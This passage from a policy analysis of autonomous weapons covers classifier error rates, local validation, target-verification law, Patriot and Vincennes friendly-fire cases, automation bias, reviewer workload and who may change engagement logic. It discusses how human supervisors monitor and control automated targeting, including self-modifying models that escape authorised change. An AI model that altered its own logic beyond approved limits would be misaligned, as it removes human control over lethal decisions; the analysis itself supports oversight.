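| 1 in 2 | 2 per cent |
| 1 in 50 | 50 per cent |
| 1 in 500 | 91 per cent |

The first row corresponds to a test with equal numbers of targets and other objects, like the earlier one with 1,000 missiles and 1,000 aircraft. A developer could truthfully report from such a test that 98 per cent of the classifier's "target" labels were right, but half of the "target" labels would be wrong when a crew used the same software in the second row's conditions.

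Other conditions in the logic can help. If the rules on speed, heading and zone removed nine in ten harmless objects before classification and kept every target, the share of wrong labels would fall from 50 to about 9 per cent. But this assumes that the remaining harmless objects are no harder to classify than those removed. A fast jet flying straight at the airfield passes the rules and is probably also the aircraft that most resembles a missile.

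Without such help, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.98 per cent to reduce wrong labels to 1 in 100. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would have to run about 15,000 harmless objects past it without one false label to show that specificity.

The calculation assumes that the two error rates hold where the weapon is used and that someone knows the share of targets. In a ground war, neither the error rates nor that share is stable. Refugees on a road, or an enemy unit that withdraws overnight, can cut the share from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500 within a day. Smoke, camouflage and damaged sensors change the error rates.

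### What only a local staff can check

A developer can test only against the landscapes, enemies and civilian life for which it has data. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) warns that even on familiar ground, a model trained on sharp images may do badly when only blurred ones are available in combat. The choice of measure can also mislead. CNAS (2025) warns that technical scores may not correlate with performance in operations, and advises programme offices to develop their measures with testers and operators. A new version of the battery's model could improve its average score while getting worse on the type of aircraft that uses this airfield most.

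*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a Center for Naval Analyses report (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), lists 565 questions about risk, collected from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of these weapons and sorted into 13 categories. It recommends that commanders use the questions as a checklist before an operation and that doctrine include such checklists. Few staffs could work through all 565 under threat of attack. Three of the categories bear directly on local conditions: whether the tests resembled the real environment, whether protected people or objects are present, and whether the mission's length and area still match what planners assumed.

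For the battery, a local staff could turn those categories into five jobs:

- run the battery for a week with its launchers disconnected, and count the harmless aircraft it would have attacked;
- list the aircraft that use the airfield but were rare or absent in the tests, such as an ally's training jets;
- compare the zone with the current airspace plan, and confirm that allied transponders answer the battery's query;
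- ask the intelligence staff which missiles, decoys and jammers the enemy has in the region, and whether the testers used them;
- set a date, or an event such as a move, after which the assessment lapses.

For the first job, the staff's recordings of a quiet week contain 3,500 harmless aircraft but perhaps no missiles, so they can show how often the battery would attack the wrong aircraft but not how many missiles it would miss. The staff needs test ranges and simulation to estimate the number of missed missiles. If it looked only at its own recordings, it would see that raising the identification threshold reduces attacks on the wrong aircraft, but it could easily overlook that the battery would also miss more missiles.

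Local knowledge also matters more for some targets than for others. A cruise missile is always a military object, but a lorry or a house becomes a lawful target only through its purpose or use. The ICRC thinks a generalised target profile is ill-suited to the cues that reveal this. An enemy lorry may carry shells in the morning and furniture in the afternoon, so validating a "military lorry" profile in advance may achieve very little, even with good local staff.

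### Verifying a target that nobody has yet seen

Under Article 57 of the same protocol, anyone who plans an attack or decides on one must do "everything feasible" to check that the target is a military objective. Lawyers disagree about when people must make this check if a weapon finds its own targets. The ICRC holds that only humans can determine whether an attack is lawful, so they must do so before activating the weapon, for every strike it might make throughout the area and time in which it is active.

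Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that nobody can complete the duty at that point. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides target verification into four parts:

- gathering information;
- judging its reliability;
- deciding whether the object is in law a legitimate target;
- confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that all this concerns, which Sari calls individuation.

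The duty to check a target applies to a particular object. Someone can know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. When the weapon is activated, there is no particular object to check, so the duty has not yet been met and the weapon has to do the last part of the check itself. NATO's ordinary procedure is similar in that a headquarters approves a target from a file, sometimes weeks ahead, and whoever fires must still positively identify it.

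Two Israeli weapons show how much the machine's share of targeting decisions can vary. The Harpy circles over an area, compares any radar signal it picks up with a stored library, and dives on a match. People have already decided that hostile radars are lawful targets, built the library and set the required certainty. The weapon's share is modest because the signal it looks for is what marks the object as a target. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that recognises targets in images, and a pilot normally assigns its target. Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches for several types of vehicle, ranks what it finds and attacks. It would use learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, so more would depend on how well the two correspond.

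Other duties also cannot be carried out until there is a particular target. For example, nobody can judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive without knowing what is near the target. Sari sees three ways to handle this. The weapon can send its data to a human, which slows the attack; it can make the judgement itself, which present AI does not do well enough; or it can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which makes it much less useful. The third is by far the easiest to test, because testers can count how often a weapon breaks off when it should, but they have no agreed answers for checking its judgements of proportionality.

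Sari argues that this creates a dilemma for the ICRC. If humans must make every legal determination before activation, and one of them is impossible before activation, then no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, which the ICRC doesn't claim. Sari would instead let machines perform any part of the duty that they can perform to the standard the law requires of people. Sari would still require human involvement where it is feasible and would give more certainty, other things being equal. Humans would not have to be involved where the military disadvantage of involving them would far outweigh the added protection, provided that the weapon can meet the required level of certainty and its military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

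The argument about timing is convincing. If a commander learns after launch that the civil air corridor has moved, and can still recall the weapon, it would be odd if the duty had already ended. The dilemma is less convincing, because the ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks as long as a human judges whether they do so well enough for the attack to comply with the law. On that reading, matching a radar signal to a library is a technical task, and the human's legal judgement is that the match will be reliable enough in this area. Sari replies that technical and legal work cannot be cleanly separated, which is a stronger objection for the imagined vehicle-hunter than for the Harpy.

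Testing bears on Sari's proviso about certainty. According to Sari, Norway's manual allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Where 1 object in 50 is a target, the classifier described above would be right 50.3 per cent of the time when it labels an object a target. If that label were the only evidence, it would barely meet Norway's standard and would surely fail the French and Spanish one. Where 1 object in 500 is a target, it would fail all three countries' standards. Whether the machine may lawfully verify targets can therefore depend on how common targets are where it is used, which its developer doesn't know.

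Sari also suggests that a weapon complies with the rule on doubt if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong answers. A threshold of 0.90 represents a legal standard of doubt only if testers have shown that, in local conditions, about nine in ten tracks scoring 0.90 are missiles. Sari treats the adequacy of the threshold as a separate question, but it is the main question for a validator.

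### Evaluators at the combatant commands

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), make the most concrete recent proposal for putting evaluators closer to operations. They model it on the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps and its use of the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and sensor data to help a staff develop targets. The corps's first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 a team of 20 could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. They give much of the credit to operators, software engineers and evaluators working together to improve the software step by step.

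They explore where else this could work in two case studies, one on resupplying artillery units with ammunition and the other on the 72-hour cycle in which staffs plan air strikes. Neither proposed tool exists yet. In both cases, the authors expect the software to be easier to get than the data, much of which sits in the spreadsheets and slides of small units. For example, a planning tool might find two F-35s and two pilots for a strike but have no data on whether those pilots are qualified to fire the missile. The authors want the Chief Digital and AI Office to pay for "data and evaluation support teams" at the combatant commands, and to spread the lessons of units such as the corps.

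This is only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons, because Maven supports human decisions and does not itself attack anything. The figure of 20 people in place of 2,000 measures labour saved and does not show whether the staff made more or fewer mistakes. The finding about data probably does apply to autonomous weapons, because a local validator would need flight schedules, transponder faults and maintenance records, which are likely to be kept in similar files. The proposed teams could take on the battery's local checks, but they are meant to help commands develop and deploy software. To act as validators, they would also need the authority to keep a weapon switched off.

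### Independence or local knowledge?

The corps's mixed team and the Department of Defense manual are in tension. Evaluators who sit with the engineers every day learn the system quickly and can get faults fixed, but they may also come to share the engineers' hopes for it. Both groups would also want the airfield traffic recordings, engineers to retrain the model and testers to check it, but a recording used for training no longer provides an independent test. Someone would have to divide the recordings as they came in and keep the testers' share away from the developers. The manual already expects the independent test set to grow over time, and local recordings would be a good source for it.

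Local evaluators also work for a commander who wants the battery running. A commander who expects a raid tonight will find it hard to ask for another week of recordings. Testers at a distant agency don't face that pressure, but they won't hear when the corridor has moved.

It is probably best to divide the work according to the evidence each group can get. The operational test agency would keep the withheld data, measure how many missiles the battery misses and define the conditions in which its results hold. A team at the combatant command would measure local false alarms and the share of targets, and decide whether the airfield falls within those conditions. Because a combatant command can cover a continent, the team would have to train someone at the battery to do the daily comparisons. The team would report to both the test agency and the commander. The commander could restrict the battery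 further but would need the agency's agreement to use it outside the tested conditions.

That rule would need exceptions. If missiles are already incoming and the local checks are half done, a commander may reasonably decide that an imperfectly validated battery is better than none. The team should then give the crew a list of what it has not yet checked, so the crew knows which identifications to distrust.

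## Can human supervisors notice when the logic is going wrong?

Even a crew that knows which identifications to distrust may miss a wrong one, because correctly and incorrectly identified tracks look much the same on the screen. The crew's chance of noticing the error depends on the kind of fault. The hypothetical battery could go wrong in at least four ways.

| Anomaly | Example at the battery | What the fire control officer could see |
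|---|---|---|
| Misclassified track | The software labels a friendly jet as a missile | Sometimes a clue, such as a height or a turn that doesn't suit a missile |
| Sensor fault | Interference makes the radar report an object that isn't there | Perhaps a track that jumps about, or one that no other radar has |
| Drift from what the validators approved | Helicopter scores creep up over a fortnight | Nothing on any single track, because the trend appears only in the records |
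| Correct output from stale data | The software applies its zone properly, but the civil corridor has moved | Nothing, unless someone compares the map with the current airspace plan |

The officer has a fair chance of noticing only the first two, and only by checking the data behind the label. A missile symbol shows the software's conclusion. To question it, the officer needs the measured height and speed, or another unit's view of the same airspace. Drift and stale data leave the console looking normal, so closer attention would not help the officer catch them. Even the signal that Annett and Giordano want for every anomaly could cover only the faults that some part of the system can detect.

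### The Tornado, March 2003

US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, and investigators reconstructed both cases in some detail. The first was a British Tornado bomber. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings.

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March, the Tornado had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. The computer based this on the aircraft's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to a friend-or-foe query. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending jet met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter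 and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. They saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, queried the track and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen.

The Tornado did not reply because its encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

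The board concluded that if the crew had waited, they would probably have seen the computer reclassify the track as the jet's path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the crew much less time to decide, under ten seconds. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's human-factors study of the shootdowns, so his figure deserves some weight. The RAF's figure seems better founded, because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions his in passing. The two sources may also have timed the decision from different moments. The difference matters because the crew could ask the neighbouring battery what it sees in the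 time the RAF gives, a minute, but probably not in ten seconds.

Most of the published British recommendations were meant to improve the evidence that reaches a crew. They included research into how the transponder fails, a live check of each aircraft's transponder after take-off, a cockpit warning for every type of failure, and closer coordination between airspace planners and the people who run operations. The Patriot criteria belonged to the Americans, so the board could only ask British liaison officers to follow up.

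US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower explanation than the RAF board. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its officials blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence by the crew. The RAF board had listed eight contributory factors, with the classification criteria first. A descending jet could still have met those criteria even if every transponder had been repaired.

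### The F/A-18, ten days later

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they apparently wanted a second look before any launch.

On 2 April, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

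Central Command gave a different account, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said operators at two batteries and the command post all mistook the jet itself for a missile. Each operator's report made the others "increasingly confident", and the command post then ordered the launch.

The two accounts disagree about whether the software was tracking a jet or nothing at all, and about whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's account, unlike Central Command's summary, explains how a missile track could appear where there was no missile, but he published it 14 years later, in what he calls a mostly personal story. In both accounts, the operators had a wrong label and no independent way to check it. Two batteries with the same type of radar and the same software can easily make the same mistake, so the second report was weaker confirmation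 than it seemed.

People can make this mistake without any software. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy movement, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that humans must keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, but accepts that software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome.

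### Faults that testers knew about

Years before the war, a series of operational tests showed that Patriot's automated logic misclassified tracks, Hawley reports. The developers did not fully correct the problem, and neither operator training nor crew procedures covered it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the errors and never tested whether they could. An Army briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), also warned that after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

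The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused any damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. With the earlier classifier, nine in ten "target" labels would be wrong if 1 in 500 objects were targets, and here targets were much rarer. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very low error rate could lead to a death. Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft.

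The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training. The Army added a fire coordination centre at battalion level, so that engagement decisions would no longer rest with two people in a van. In its 2006 test of the upgraded software, with soldiers at the consoles, simulated friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the upgrade required more of operators than the training standard prepared them for.

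By 2017 the Army had added oversight to the engagement chain and was teaching crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thought these were real improvements, but similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the Army study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After 35 years with Patriot, Hawley concluded that people are very poor at supervising automation that rarely requires them to intervene, and that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably.

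### USS Vincennes, where the data were right

Distrusting the software would have helped the Patriot crews but not the crew of USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner correctly. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the system's recordings with what the crew reported.

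The first error was misidentifying the airliner. It had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. An operator selected its track and queried its transponder, but the equipment remained set to receive replies from the area around the airfield as the airliner flew away. It picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced that the track was an F-14 fighter.

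The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings. When it was between 15 and 12 nautical miles away, the tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the captain, began reporting that it was descending. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. The recordings show that the airliner was climbing throughout and was above 12,000 feet when he made the decision.

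Navy medical staff who advised the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. Once the coordinator believed that the aircraft was an F-14, he seems to have unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. One supervisor also misremembered the aircraft as being at 7,800 feet and 6 miles away when the missile struck it. Investigators found that it did not fall to that height until 33 seconds later.

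Someone with a different frame of mind could see the error. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet. He judged it no threat because of its course, its lack of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and past experience. He then turned his attention to another aircraft.

Officials disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the false report of a descent was unlikely to have been decisive, given the gunfight, the unanswered warnings and the short time. He still recommended that the main display show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, and that senior officers confirm any important report that arrives just before the captain must decide.

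Those two measures might also have helped the Patriot crews. Telling operators to trust the machine less would suit a Patriot crew, but the Vincennes crew needed to trust it more, and nobody knows beforehand which advice will be right. A display that shows the measured height beside the software's label lets the crew check both the label and their own theory.

Such errors still happen. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some of them systemic. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during attacks by Iranian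 aircraft, missiles and drones. U.S. CENTCOM's initial statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), gave no cause, so it does not show whether automation contributed.

### Experiments on automation bias

The Army's investigators blamed the Patriot shootdowns partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Investigators can only infer this bias afterwards from what a crew did, but researchers can test for it in an experiment by varying who or what gives the advice while keeping the task the same.

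Horowitz and Kahn did this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received a recommendation and could then change their answers. The recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the researchers varied how much testing and training they said the adviser had had. A control group received no recommendation. The change in each person's answers shows how far the advice swayed them, and comparing the two kinds of adviser separates trust in AI from an ordinary willingness to take advice.

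People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected people's answers.

If soldiers follow the same curve, a short introductory course could leave operators more trusting than no course at all. This inference is tentative because the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Its participants were also members of the public who answered a survey and faced no real threat. Horowitz and Kahn chose the public partly so that experts' prior training would not distort comparisons between countries, but a military would want to study the effects of that training. The Army's 2006 Patriot test is better evidence of those effects,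 even though it was not a controlled experiment on bias.

### The Minab school strike

In early 2026, a deadly strike on a school in Minab during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, brought these worries into American politics. On 11 March a group of senators wrote to Hegseth about the school bombing and other civilian casualties. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites press reports that the military was using Claude, Anthropic's language model, inside the Maven targeting software during the campaign, and that AI had sped up target production.

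Those facts show that AI was used in the campaign, but not that it selected the school. To establish that, an investigator would need the target's history, including who or what first proposed the building, which data described it and how old those data were. A reviewer should have checked what the building was being used for, regardless of whether software or an analyst proposed it. Finding out whether AI played a part would therefore not clear the reviewers or explain why they approved the strike.

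If the underlying data were out of date, the case would belong in the last row of the table above, where the output looks normal and only a comparison with newer information reveals the error. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it is unclear whether analysts have the capacity to assess AI recommendations and intervene. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, Oliverio reported.

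### How many recommendations can one person check?

Some of that capacity is simple arithmetic. Suppose targeting software produces 240 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes 30 seconds. Each hour then brings 7,200 seconds of checking, which is full-time work for two reviewers. One reviewer working alone has 15 seconds for each recommendation. In general, a staff needs at least

reviewers = recommendations per hour × seconds per check ÷ 3,600.

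The result is a bare minimum, since it leaves no time for breaks or hard cases. If a reviewer spends five minutes calling another headquarters about one building, ten other recommendations go unchecked or join a queue that never clears. Three reviewers on duty would be more realistic. Staffing that around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take nine people, not counting cover for leave.

The staff also has to decide how the reviewer should use those 30 seconds. A reviewer who looks at the same image the software scored will tend to agree with the software. Checking a recent image from another sensor, or a list of protected sites, gives the reviewer a chance to find something the software missed.

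Now suppose that 1 recommendation in 50 is wrong, so that about five wrong ones arrive each hour. If the two reviewers catch four in five, one still gets through every hour. Better software makes fewer errors, but their rarity makes the reviewers' job harder. At 1 error in 500, each reviewer would see a wrong recommendation only about once every four hours, after approving nearly 500 good ones, and Hawley thinks people do this kind of monitoring badly.

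A force could measure how well reviewers catch errors by inserting known errors into the queue, blocking anyone from acting on them, and counting how many the reviewers reject. If the proportion rejected fell below a set level, the commander could add reviewers or slow the software. With one reviewer spending 30 seconds on each check, the software could issue at most 120 recommendations an hour.

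### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The group argues that without at least a few seconds, an operator would simply approve whatever the weapon proposes. Operational commanders could waive the minimum, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. The proposal would also make semi-autonomous operation the default and allow full autonomy only when someone justifies it for a particular mission.

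Engineers can build a fixed number of seconds into the software, and an inspector can check it from the time stamps. They can't do either with a standard like "appropriate levels of human judgment". Five seconds would also be enough to catch an obvious error, such as when a drone's camera shows an ambulance.

The proposed legal minimum of five seconds is not enough to investigate anything that isn't obvious. More time alone might not help either. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, by the better-founded estimate, and the captain of the Vincennes had more than three and a half. Both needed better information more than they needed more time. The proposal exempts defensive systems, so it probably would not have covered either case anyway. A commander under pressure might also treat the minimum as the standard. At five seconds per recommendation, one reviewer could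 approve 720 an hour, three times the number that two people can review at 30 seconds each.

The law would also have to define how the five seconds are counted. If 20 drones present targets to one operator at once, and each waits five seconds, the operator has a quarter of a second per target. A useful rule would count the time a person can give each attack. It would also need to cover weapons that have lost their radio link, since an operator can't use the five seconds if the weapon can't reach them. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that lost communications are the strongest operational case for autonomy, so commanders would presumably request waivers in many of the situations where supervision is weakest.

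The proposal is a useful minimum standard for offensive weapons, mainly because it would rule out attacks that nobody had a chance to stop. But it is a weak measure of supervision. Congress would learn more by requiring each force to show what share of planted errors its operators catch at their normal working pace.

### Watching patterns instead of single attacks

If people are poor at judging attacks one by one, they could supervise patterns across many attacks. Someone away from the console would examine a day's or a week's decisions together and look for changes that can't be seen in any single decision.

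For example, the battery's identification model should make about five false identifications a day at the 0.90 threshold, based on the earlier figures. An analyst could count them each morning by comparing the model's output with the flight records. If the errors are independent, chance alone would produce 12 or more on about one day in 180, so an analyst who investigated every such count would have about two false alarms a year.

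If the true error rate then doubled to ten a day, the count would reach 12 on about three days in ten, and the analyst would typically notice within three or four days. Weekly totals are more reliable. With 35 errors expected and an alarm at 51, the analyst would detect a doubling about 99 per cent of the time, but only after a full week of bad identifications. In practice errors would cluster because the same flights recur, so the staff should set the alarm from their own recordings.

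This approach suits drift, which an operator is very unlikely to notice, and it gives the work to someone who isn't deciding whether to fire. But it could not have saved the Tornado, because a single jet with a dead transponder is not a pattern. It also depends on finding out afterwards what each object was. Over an airfield, staff can usually establish this from the flight schedule by the next morning. In a town under attack, they may learn who was in a vehicle weeks later, or never, and a series of mistaken attacks would look successful.

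Patriot's testers had in effect done this kind of work before 2003 and found a pattern of misclassified tracks, but their finding made no difference to the crews in Kuwait. The count of 12 could protect people only if the analyst had the authority to suspend automatic mode that morning and a duty to tell the crew why.

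## Who may change the logic during operations, and under what checks?

Suspending automatic mode protects friendly aircraft but slows the airfield's defence against missiles, so the commander will want someone to correct the logic within days, while a new procurement takes years. Enemies and allies can also make changes necessary. An enemy who learns that the battery ignores anything slower than 200 metres per second can send slower missiles, and an ally can send jets of a type absent from the training data. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, warned that operators find it increasingly hard to predict how a system will perform against an enemy who adapts.

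Users also find new purposes for their weapons. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems describes how aircrews learned to use the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built for fixed targets such as buildings, against moving vehicles by changing their tactics. Adapting an autonomous weapon will often mean changing its logic, and according to the guidebook, testers will probably have to show that the adaptation works.

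ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and wants certification before the contract is awarded. This is true of design. A battery that keeps no record of its scores, or cannot reload an earlier model, will not gain those abilities in a week. But the battery's zone, threshold and map can still change. The RAF board's main criticism of the Patriot criteria was that they were too broad for the missiles Iraq had, and a later edit might have corrected that too.

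### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example at the battery | Who could make it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Raise the identification threshold from 0.90 to 0.97 | A trained officer, in minutes | The battery misses more missiles |
| Rule | Add a condition on altitude | Programmers, in days or weeks | The new rule conflicts with an old one, or the enemy flies around it |
| Reference data | Load a new airspace map or transponder code | The crew or a specialist staff, in minutes or days | Sound software acts on wrong facts |
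| Learned model | Retrain it on an ally's jets | Engineers, probably with the manufacturer, in weeks | It gets worse at recognising other aircraft |

A small edit can greatly increase the risk. Widening the zone from 25 to 40 km takes one entry on a screen, but it makes the area about 2.6 times as large and could put a civil airport inside it.

Retraining is the hardest change to check because it can adjust every internal number in the model at once. Suppose the old model mistakes 10 of 1,000 recorded aircraft for missiles and the retrained model mistakes only 6. The new model may have corrected nine old errors and made five new ones. Those five new errors could all be on tanker aircraft that the old model always recognised. The battery would then endanger tanker crews, and the fire control officer would have no reason to distrust its labels. Testers can find such new errors only by comparing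 the two models' results for each aircraft.

Some models keep learning while in use. The Department of Defense guidebook calls this dynamic learning and says it is not yet widespread. Test results for such a model describe it only as it was when tested. The guidebook warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new experience replaces nearly all of the original training. If a battery encountered 500 aircraft a day and no missiles for a year, its model might lose the ability to recognise a missile. The guidebook also mentions a possible advantage, since an enemy can learn to predict a system that never changes. But no officer authorises the changes that the model makes to itself, which is hard to reconcile with making a named person responsible for revisions. A force could get much of the benefit by keeping the model fixed in the weapon, collecting recordings and retraining it elsewhere.

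### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

US Navy crews already write part of their own engagement logic. On Aegis ships, a central computer called Command and Decision controls the radar and weapons according to conditional rules called doctrine statements, which are settings for one ship rather than doctrine in the usual military sense. Most of the public detail comes from Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, interviewed Captain Galluch, a former commander of USS Ramage, and watched sailors run mock engagements under him.

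The ship has four levels of control:

- in manual, the crew carries out each engagement;
- in Semi-Auto, the computer does part of the work of aiming, and a human decides whether to fire;
- in Auto SM, the computer does more of it, but a human must still act before the ship fires;
- in Auto-Special, the ship fires at any threat that meets the stated parameters unless a human intervenes.

Each doctrine statement applies one of the three automated levels to a type of threat. A captain could use Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which may give less warning.

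The ship's doctrine review board, the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis, starts drafting the doctrine statements months before a deployment. It considers the expected missions, intelligence assessments and the region, and makes recommendations to the captain, who approves the statements. The crew tests how the statements overlap and groups them into packages, including one for mass attacks that the captain can activate with a single button.

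When the ship arrives in its operating area, the crew tests the statements again with the Fire Inhibit Switch set to safe. This key-operated switch cuts the weapons off electrically, so the crew can see whether anything in the surroundings would have made the ship fire. Only the captain may activate the statements, unless the captain delegates that authority in written orders to the tactical action officer on watch.

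*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, requires manuals to cover how crews insert doctrine to "adjust and select automated system reactions" and to give crews information useful for developing ship doctrine. This supports the general picture, though the specification does not describe the approval process.

This arrangement has a named post, clear authority and a written record. Its checks have little independence, at least in Scharre's account, because the people who write the statements also test them and work for the captain who approves them. The Navy relies instead on experience. Galluch had served for 18 years, on three earlier Aegis ships, before taking command of Ramage. In the first Patriot shootdown, by contrast, a 22-year-old second lieutenant made the decision, applying rules that others had written years before.

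The arrangement may therefore not suit every force. Hawley told Scharre that Aegis crews get constant feedback because they use the system every day at sea, while Patriot crews mostly watch screens where little happens. The Army also judges Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they keep ready, which discourages harder training. The Navy's record has also worsened. Scharre wrote in 2018 that nothing like the Vincennes shootdown had happened for nearly 30 years, but in 2024 USS Gettysburg, also an Aegis ship, shot down an American jet.

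Doctrine statements are best used to set limits around a learned model. The airfield's commander could leave the battery's model unchanged and allow automatic fire only at tracks that score above 0.97 and come from the north, where no friendly aircraft fly. Every other track would need a human decision. A crew can write, read and test a statement like that, but cannot do the same with the model. A test with the weapons disabled cannot show how many real missiles the ship would miss, and neither could the airfield's recordings of a quiet week.

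### Reprogramming for electronic warfare

Electronic warfare offers a precedent for changes that are too specialised for a crew to make. Military aircraft carry receivers and jammers that identify radars by comparing their signals with stored mission data. If an enemy alters a radar's signal, the data are out of date and the aircraft may not recognise the threat. The U.S. Air Force's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (1994) set requirements for updating these systems. Its later manual, *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), assigns each step for combat aircraft as follows.

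| Step | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 453rd Electronic Warfare Squadron; aircrews, through their wing's electronic warfare officer | Flag signals outside known limits; report faults noticed in flight |
| Assess | 53rd Electronic Warfare Group, with the major command | Work out the effect on each system and suggest interim tactics |
| Rewrite and test | 53rd Electronic Warfare Group | Change the mission data, then test them in a laboratory and, if required, in flight |
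| Approve | Operations director of the major command | Authorise units to install the change |
| Load | The unit's commander, advised by the electronic warfare officer; maintenance crews | Choose the software, install it and report within 72 hours of finishing |

A major command is one of the Air Force's large divisions, such as Air Combat Command. The manual sets three priorities for changes. In an emergency, the specialists work around the clock and aim to release the change within 24 hours of someone validating the need for it. For urgent changes they aim for 72 hours, though they and the command can negotiate a different time. Routine changes wait for a scheduled update.

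The specialists first send a message describing the problem and recommending interim tactics, so units can act before the fix is ready. A second message explains what will happen if a unit does or doesn't install the change. The major command's approval is "authorization, not direction", so the local commander can still decide what to load.

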